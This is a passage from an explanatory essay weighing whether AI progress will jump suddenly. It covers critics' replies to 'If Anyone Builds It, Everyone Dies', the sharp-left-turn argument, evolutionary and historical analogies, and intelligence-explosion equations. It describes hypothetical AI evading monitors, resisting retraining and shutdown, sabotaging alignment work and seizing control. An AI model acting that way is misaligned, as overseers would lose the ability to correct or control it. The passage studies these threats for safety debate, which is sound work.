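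The first version of Collier's review said "intelligence explosion" where the current one says "fast takeoff". Max Harms answered the first version in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which goes through the book's main points in order. The early points closely match the first two steps of the takeover argument and add that AI will eventually surpass people. Harms finds nothing in them that depends on the speed of progress. He guesses that Collier thinks speed matters for a further point, that people get only one chance. He disagrees that it does, arguing that a failed takeover by a weaker AI would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

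Harms says the same about Sable's new scaling law, which he compares to two real breakthroughs: the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He also says that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. Mowshowitz agrees with Harms and compares reading Collier's criticism to watching someone argue "with a phantom".

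The plot supports Harms on self-improvement, since Sable improves itself after the takeover, and Collier accepted the correction. But she replied that Sable still "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape, and with a plan to take over the world within months. Moving self-improvement later doesn't remove that sudden change. Harms's list also explains why AI could be dangerous at any speed, but it doesn't answer Collier's main question, which was why nobody could learn enough to prevent a catastrophe.

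### The comparison with o1 and GPT-5

One commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* thought nearly every sentence in Collier's description of Sable was false. In the book, Galvanic's engineers had built the latent reasoning before the night began. The book also says that models as far back as 2024 had thought about how to avoid retraining, so Sable is only the first clever enough to find a plan that works. The commenter pointed out that some AI has to be the first in any version of the story, however gradual.

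The same commenter argued that real models also combine several advances at once. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-5 was trained to use tools such as web search and running code, learned to reason in a private scratchpad while trying to solve hard problems that its developers could score, and learned from large amounts of data generated by another AI. The commenter counted these as three huge breakthroughs in one generation, and said the comparison would work equally well for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The commenter guessed that all three probably first came together in one large training run that lasted weeks with little supervision. Even so, the commenter expected real progress to be somewhat more continuous than the Sable story, and found the story stranger than about 80% of the futures that current trends suggest.

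Collier conceded that the engineers had built the latent reasoning, but noted that Sable then develops another way of thinking that they did not expect and cannot read. She also thought the commenter had missed that Sable is the first model in the book to deliberately change its own training to become a better reasoner. She considered this very different from a model coming up with the idea of wanting new skills when somebody prompts it.

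The two also disagreed about a dilemma Collier had posed earlier. If Sable is only a stronger version of o1, developers should be able to learn something about containing it from o1's failures, and if they can't, there must be a radical break between the two systems. The commenter answered that safeguards often fail when conditions change, even if developers have studied earlier failures. In the book's example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse forbidden requests, but in 2024 users were still getting around this by asking in Portuguese. Sable's monitors would fail for a similar reason, because it thinks in a new way. Collier replied that many methods of supervision have worked well, so the record is a reason for great care as AI advances but doesn't prove that people will fail.

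The comparison with GPT-5 is good evidence that several important advances can arrive in one model. It is weaker evidence for a jump like Sable's, because OpenAI could still test, correct and replace o1 and GPT-5 after their release. Collier's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that studying earlier models might teach developers something useful but not enough. The book's defenders take this position, which doesn't require a radical break but makes near-certainty harder to justify, because someone then has to say how much would be enough.

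### The missing years

MacAskill complains that the book skips the period he considers crucial, when AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. His plan of using each AI to help align the next would have to work during this period, and people would also get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like. He still expects fast progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year.

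The Sable story leaves little room for MacAskill's approach of having near-human AIs do alignment work. A smaller AI watches Sable overnight, and Galvanic has no trusted system of similar ability to help. But MacAskill's approach also has a weakness, because near-human AIs with hidden aims might do the alignment work badly on purpose, and people would have to notice.

A defender of the book replied that slower progress would help only as much as having ten years instead of one would help an alchemist trying to make gold. Progress probably won't stay smooth all the way to superintelligence, since trends in technology often hold for a few years and then give way to new ones. Like Harms, this defender called current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it would remain insufficient if researchers had help from nearly human-level AI and extra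 time gained by keeping untrustworthy systems under control. This is a better question than whether progress will be sudden, because the alchemist comparison assumes that researchers lack the basic science and will continue to lack it. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about that, but it is a claim about how hard alignment is, and they would have to defend it even if everyone agreed on the speed of AI progress.

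### Whether the book draws too sharp a line

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that history is full of unwarranted risks, and he doesn't expect good intentions or the market to make AI safe. His main disagreement is that their view is "binary", while he believes reality is much more continuous. He objects to their sharp threshold before superintelligence and to their hard distinction between systems that people "grow" through training and those they "craft" by design.

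Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of objection in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* by returning to the nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. The physics is the same in both cases. With the figures they use elsewhere in the supplement, 0.98 and 1.02, a hundred neutrons would become about 13 after a hundred rounds in the first case and about 720 in the second. A small, smooth change in a cause can therefore change the result sharply. That answers Barak's general point about continuity, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. They admit they don't know where any thresholds are or how close today's systems are to them.

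They then say that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to their argument. The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act early, because there may be very little time left if people wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task.

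That case for acting early depends only on a jump being possible. Somebody who gave a jump a 20% chance could accept the argument, because a policy that works only if progress is gradual would have a 20% chance of failing.

### Which claims need a jump

Most of the book's case doesn't depend on a sudden jump. AIs could acquire unwanted aims and become strong enough to act on them through gradual progress, and people would still face a first critical try. The case also doesn't require one AI to be far ahead of the rest.

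Sable's night does need a jump, at least in the ability to get past supervision. But the book presents that night as an illustration, and only the story's ending as a real prediction. According to SuperSummary, a coda to the story compares the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

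The comparison works for an AI that is already far stronger than people and has aims that conflict with theirs. The critics doubt that people will inevitably build one before they learn how to give it better aims. A jump would make that failure much more likely, because it would leave no time for study and could make earlier lessons out of date. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, the participant who brought up *Challenger* claimed only that AI research might end up with similar problems. A critic pointed to the word "might" and said that the book's argument works only if a discontinuity is almost certain.

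This goes slightly too far. Failure could also be nearly certain without a jump if alignment is so hard that years of research, with help from increasingly capable AIs, would hardly improve the odds. But the authors would then need strong evidence that alignment is this hard, and the Sable story can't provide it because Galvanic never gets to spend those years studying systems almost as capable as Sable.

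## Comparisons with human evolution and past technologies

Yudkowsky and Soares base their belief in a sharp boundary largely on one historical case, the evolution of humans. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, and their brains still share most of their design, though the human brain is about three times as heavy. Yet their abilities differ enormously, since humans have travelled to the Moon while chimpanzees use tools such as sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference to what it can do, a modest change to an AI might too.

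### The chimpanzee comparison

Scott Alexander compares growth in primate brains with growth in AI models on Astral Codex Ten. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Alexander suggests that most increases of that size may bring ordinary improvements and one may bring an AI that can take over.

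Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that some small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind design must produce very wide abilities. Natural selection can't have added very many genes in the time available, yet humans became able to master a huge range of subjects at once. Their ancestors survived by chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting each other, and much the same brains later built nuclear power plants. Chimpanzees are also one of his examples of a precursor that had most of the technology but very little of the impact.

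The leap took seven million years, which is sudden only by the standards of evolution. There were species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language and spread across most of the Old World but had no mathematics. Alexander tries converting the leap to an AI timescale. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI is about one year. He calls the conversion forced, and nothing suggests that the two timescales should be proportional.

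### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses the same history to predict a "sharp left turn". He expects some team to eventually build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need to practise its most dangerous feats, just as humanity reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. The good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not extend in the same way.

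He models this second part on what happened to human aims. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. Apes don't know this, but they eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and these drives lead them to spread their genes. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand what natural selection had been favouring, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They went on enjoying food, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

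Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking carries over to new situations, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not.

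He thinks abilities carry over better than aims because an agent can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. An agent with false beliefs does badly whatever its aims. No comparable pressure pushes every agent towards one set of aims, and a capable agent has a reason to resist shutdown whichever aims it has. None of this requires the AI to redesign itself, just as humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

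The prediction is that an AI's abilities will widen suddenly and its aims will fail to keep up. Its aims could also fail to keep up if its abilities widened gradually, but developers might then see good behaviour begin to fail in systems they could still control. Soares concedes that his view has the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little new evidence in advance. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Until someone has that understanding, much of the case for a sudden turn depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

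### What natural selection was rewarding

Christiano thinks the comparison with human evolution fails because natural selection and AI developers select for different things. Chimpanzees did not survive by inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture, so natural selection hardly favored those abilities. It doesn't favor a trait because the trait will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to adopt such changes as they become available.

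Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have missed such an easy gain.

Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but "far from fully convincing". He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. AI researchers have missed big ideas before, as when they dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons*.

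Ngo also suggests that culture may become useful quite abruptly, regardless of what natural selection rewards. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. Raising accuracy by just five percentage points, to 95%, doubles that to about twenty, and each further halving of the error rate doubles it again. If this effect explains the human leap, a breeder who selected animals for culture from the start would have seen the same steep rise.

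Ngo also argues that an insight that makes better use of compute has a larger effect if researchers find it late, when they have more compute to use it on. He adds that researchers choose what to reward rather than designing an AI's abilities in detail. If they reward whatever is easiest to measure, they could miss something important, much as natural selection did. A commenter replied that even clumsy developers would produce fairly continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

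The disagreement between Christiano and Ngo comes down to what would happen in an experiment that nobody can run, in which people breed monkeys for many generations and always choose those that seem to be getting closest to a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar leap.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI built for general use might follow a different curve. GPT-3 could already handle a wider range of problems than an animal at a comparable stage, though in a shallower way. But he objected that Christiano finds a difference between AI and evolution and then assumes smooth progress without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump but doesn't show that progress will be smooth. That requires other evidence, such as the history of technology.

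### Culture and accumulated knowledge

Robin Hanson attributes human success mostly to culture. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, he reads the literature as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He says evidence of important architectural differences between humans and other primates would influence his view.

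Hanson also argues that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because separate species don't exchange genes, so chimpanzees could not acquire a useful change in a human ancestor's brain. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he stressed that people and firms can copy each other. Even a large advance in AI therefore need not leave everyone else as far behind as the chimpanzees, unless its inventor can keep it secret.

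Hanson also disputes the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. In a passage quoted in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020), he argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, describes gaining abstract thought as a step from zero to one, which humans have already taken. This counts against a second leap of the same kind above human level, but it doesn't show that a machine would reach human level gradually.

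*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), is the most detailed reply. It won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. An animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies nearly all of that learning is lost and only its genes remain, which change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, it would make about 1.2 billion updates while genetic evolution takes one step. If culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

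On Pope's account, human brains improved smoothly, and human capabilities grew suddenly when people began to pass on what they had learned. He doesn't expect a similar jump in AI, because developers already put most of their compute into one large training run and keep the result. He thinks it would be absurd for them to copy evolution by deleting a model after billions of training steps and keeping only a slight adjustment to the design of the next one. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they gather useful new training data much faster than human scientists can.

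One objection to Pope is that animals already had ways to pass on learning, such as young monkeys imitating their parents. If better transmission was so valuable and easy to get, it is odd that it didn't evolve much earlier. Perhaps something rarer caused the human leap, such as the first few ideas good enough to spread and improve by themselves. This doesn't refute Pope, since speech conveys far more than imitation, but his claim that AI lacks the cause of the human leap depends on his having identified that cause correctly.

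Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that passing on ideas is only one of three ingredients, along with telling good ideas from bad ones and continuing to build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. Byrnes thought an AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge. He wrote before AI had proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, so his account of what AI lacks is out of date. The distinction still matters because an AI could get the first ingredient from human text and acquire the other two later, perhaps quickly.

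Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that Pope's two remaining routes to a fast takeoff look a lot like human culture. AIs that improve the training of other AIs would be doing roughly what people did when they learned to teach. He also rejects Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities. He reasons that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would count that as evidence against such a jump, so the leap in human abilities must be at least weak evidence for one.

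The inference is sound, but how much the human case should change an estimate depends on what caused the human leap. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that AI will jump, and thinks a leap in human evolution was twice as likely if minds in general tend to jump than if they don't, should raise that estimate to 33%. The more confident they are in Pope's explanation, the closer that factor of two gets to one, and the less the estimate should change.

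Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether AI systems would keep behaving well after a jump in capability. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects that none of the advances would conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. Mowshowitz replies that all of these come from systems of similar ability, while the worry is about much stronger ones.

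### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. The researchers collected promising examples from their own knowledge, searches and public suggestions, then found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as building height and the speed of transatlantic messages. They measured each advance by how many years early it came compared with the past trend. For example, if a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, reaching 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

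The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was over 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
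| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
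| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The size of some of these jumps depends on how you model the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating, as the data suggest.

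In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) looked for what the cases had in common. Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as its size, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all other measures. None of the six trends that tracked something closer to a product's main purpose had a large jump. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, though six trends is a small sample. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time.

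About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to have one, they treat this share as an upper bound for technology in general. The results are harder to turn into a probability for AI. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, or about 1% in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and at that rate a run of 50 new records would have about a 50% chance of including one. AI sets records very often, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts years or records.

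The size threshold is also a problem. In a field that doubles its performance every year, a 100-year jump would be a 2^100-fold improvement. A three-year jump would be only an eightfold improvement, but it could carry an AI past the level needed for takeover before anyone had studied the levels in between. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuities of ten years or more, but each had a point a few years ahead of its trend. The study is therefore good evidence against 100-year jumps in AI, but weak evidence against the smaller jumps that would matter for takeover.

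### Nuclear weapons

Explosives show how large a jump can be and how much its size depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice, doubling about every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. That was a further 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years.

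The same page finds no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with the cost of the whole programme included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, but conventional bombs also needed casings and other parts, so the true gap was smaller. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per person killed, and finds nuclear weapons roughly level with firebombing during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950. Judged by cost alone, the improvement was fast but spread over several years.

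Experts partly anticipated the jump in power that nuclear weapons brought. According to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, and the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on building them. People still argue about how much of the suddenness came from physics. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer attributes some of it to the huge effort of producing uranium and plutonium, and another objects that this explains away a real discontinuity.

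Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the bomb is also a different precedent from Yudkowsky's reactor. In the reactor, a chain reaction suddenly sustained itself, whereas the bomb's leap in explosive power came mainly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. For AI, the reactor would correspond to self-improvement that suddenly sustains itself, and the bomb to a new method that is far better than the old ones from the start, so each possibility needs its own evidence.

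### Horses, aircraft and missiles

Steady improvement in a technology can have a sudden effect, as it did when engines replaced horses. Steam engines date from the early 1700s, and for two centuries people used more and more horses even as engines improved. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine at first costs ten times as much as a horse for the same work, and that its cost falls by 5% a year. The horse is cheaper for the first 45 years. Fourteen years later, the engine costs half as much as the horse and hardly anyone would choose the horse, even though the engine improved at the same rate throughout. In reality the change took decades, because engines became cheaper than horses for some jobs before others and farmers had to buy the machines. Companies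 can install a new AI model much faster than farmers could buy tractors.

Two of the large jumps in the AI Impacts study have a similar explanation. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, little faster than the best ocean liners, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further each year, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first aeroplane to cross non-stop, in 1919, flew around four times as fast as the fastest liner.

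The jump in speed was unavoidable once missiles could cross an ocean, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, and must start out extremely fast to travel that far. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. The record for crossing the Atlantic would not have helped, because it improved smoothly until an aeroplane broke it. People might be able to predict a similar jump in AI if they knew which abilities a takeover would require and could measure them.

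### Choosing the right comparison

Past cases show that jumps are possible, and that large ones are uncommon on most measures. They can't settle whether AI is an exception, because AI resembles several past cases in different ways. Ngo notes that, unlike most technologies in the AI Impacts study, AI depends directly on a resource that keeps getting exponentially cheaper, namely compute. He would rather compare AI with fields that rely on DNA sequencing, which also keeps getting exponentially cheaper.

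Alexander calls the usual argument about how fast AI will develop "reference class tennis". One side expects slow progress because AI is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other expects fast progress because it is an invention like the atomic bomb. He parodies this reasoning by adding that AI might also be slow because it comes in a hard case, like a turtle. Alexander was persuaded not to put much weight on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

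Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, collected the arguments for a jump and found none of them very compelling, but suspected the collection was missing something because many people who had studied the question disagreed. Grace also thought a takeover could happen without a jump, though this seemed less likely. Yudkowsky had reviewed many of the same comparisons in 2013 and decided they conflicted too much to be a guide. He wanted people to work out how quickly AI would improve if AI were doing the research.

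## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have used equations to model the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Similar loops are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. To produce a jump, the AI loop would have to speed up sharply from one round to the next.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

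Let A stand for the capability of AI on some numerical scale. The standard model makes the speed of improvement depend only on A:

rate of improvement = k × A^p.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how the pace changes as AI gets better. If p is 0, AI improves by the same amount every year. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

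More exactly, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p is 1.2, this factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ... approaches 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, at which point the equation makes A infinite. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

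| Growth exponent (p) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 2 | Half | 2 years |

Growth becomes explosive late. With p at 1.2, ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, and the tenth still takes about three and a half months. All later doublings together take less than two years. People who work on these models generally expect some limit to stop the growth before capability becomes infinite, and they use the equation for the period before that limit.

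### From researchers to the exponent

The value of p depends on how research works. Several recent models borrow their account of research from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed in 1995 that

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ (delta) measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the work they get done. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number gets only about 1.4 times as much done, because researchers duplicate or hinder each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the technology improves.

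With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down as the easy ideas run out. Full automation changes this, because the number of researchers is no longer fixed. Suppose A measures software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computation. If a company keeps the same computers and doubles A, it can run twice as many AI researchers on them. So L = C × A, where C is the company's compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

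rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the standard model with p = 1 + λ − β. The loop speeds up if λ > β, because the extra labour from each improvement then more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Many writers describe the same balance with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Both r and p exceed 1 only when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 and p is 1.3. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is still 2 but p is 1.5, so growth speeds up more sharply. The value of r therefore determines whether the loop accelerates, but not how fast. Some writers also use the letter r for the exponent p, which causes confusion.

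Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that software progress could keep accelerating even if hardware stopped improving. This matters more for a sudden jump than hardware feedback loops do, because a company can deploy new software almost immediately but needs years to build a chip factory. A companion report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates what happens after AI automates all AI research. It holds compute constant and makes research labour rise in proportion to software quality. It also assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so software progress at ten times today's rate would make overall progress only five times as fast while compute stayed fixed.

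### Why generation time matters

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines when these equations produce an asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. When the rate of improvement is a power of A, as in the standard model, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on that formula. If the rate is A × log(A) instead, the number of digits in A grows exponentially. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

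A rate like this could arise if the AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord regards this as a narrow case because slightly harder ideas or slightly more duplicated work would prevent it. His result about generation time (the time one AI system needs to produce its improved successor) applies much more widely.

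The standard model treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding immediately back into research. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains.

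Training runs for the most advanced models can take three months or more, which allows about four generations a year. Capability then grows 16-fold in a year if each generation doubles it, and 10,000-fold if each multiplies it by ten. If the multiplier itself grows, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, capability grows 1,024-fold in the first year and far more in the next. None of these patterns has a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite in a finite time.

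An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If the first generation takes three months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, an endless series of generations fits into six months. But if the times shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of the original three months, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. When the times do shrink fast enough, capability goes to infinity even if each generation adds only the same small amount.

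Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign its scaffold (the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) in seconds, but a fixed model that only rewrites its scaffold would soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months, and new kinds of chip-making equipment take decades. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would be faster than exponential while automation cut generation time from human speed to machine speed, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally flatten as AI approached some limit.

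Progress could still be dangerous without an asymptote. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without any change in the shape of the curve. The minimum generation time that prevents an asymptote also makes progress come in larger steps, which complicates testing AI as it improves. If research ran at ten times today's pace and a company trained a new model every three months, each would be two and a half years ahead of the last at today's rate of progress.

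Ord also shows that nobody could recognise an approaching asymptote from growth figures alone. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it might seem to be heading for an asymptote, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching one. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

### More copies or better minds

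In most of these models, AI becomes cheaper to run, so a company can run more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled. The difference matters for takeover. A million copies of a harmless system could do a great deal of research, but the equation doesn't show whether they could produce a system far cleverer than themselves.

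This could bias the results in either direction. AI researchers could choose to work on intelligence as well as efficiency, so Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. One brilliant researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, in which case research on intelligence would have lower returns.

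Intelligence is hard to measure, and whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale. For example, when a chess program gains Elo points at a steady rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A measure can even reach infinity after a small improvement. If an AI that scored 99% on some set of tasks stops making mistakes, its score rises only to 100%, but its average time between failures becomes infinite.

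Progress could also explode in some subjects but not others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has many tasks that can be checked this way, but biology has fewer. An AI that became superhuman at writing AI software might therefore remain ordinary, at least for a while, at some other skills a takeover would require.

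### Estimates of the returns to research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) examines whether r is above 1 in computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. The paper estimates research effort from the number of published papers, and progress from how much less computation newer software needed to match older software's performance. Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

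The uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so in those fields the data fit a feedback loop that slows down as well as one that accelerates. The input data are also poor. Language models depend on ideas from other fields, such as a method for training deep networks that came from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, and had to assume that the rate had been constant.

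They also estimated r with a different method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. The result was an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. However, the figures leave out outside research that OpenAI could use. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

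Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, used the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might be. They averaged the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives p = 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. After eight or nine doublings, about a year and a half after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

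Although progress would be ten times as fast as today by month 17, the first 17 months would contain only eight and a half doublings, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. Progress then goes from ten times to a hundred times today's pace in less than two months, and the equation reaches its asymptote at 19 months. That is too short for a single three-month training run, so the first 17 months of the calculation are much more believable than the last two.

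The timing also depends on λ, and a value of 1.40 is hard to accept because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, although Jones introduced λ to allow for duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately. If we keep r the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5.

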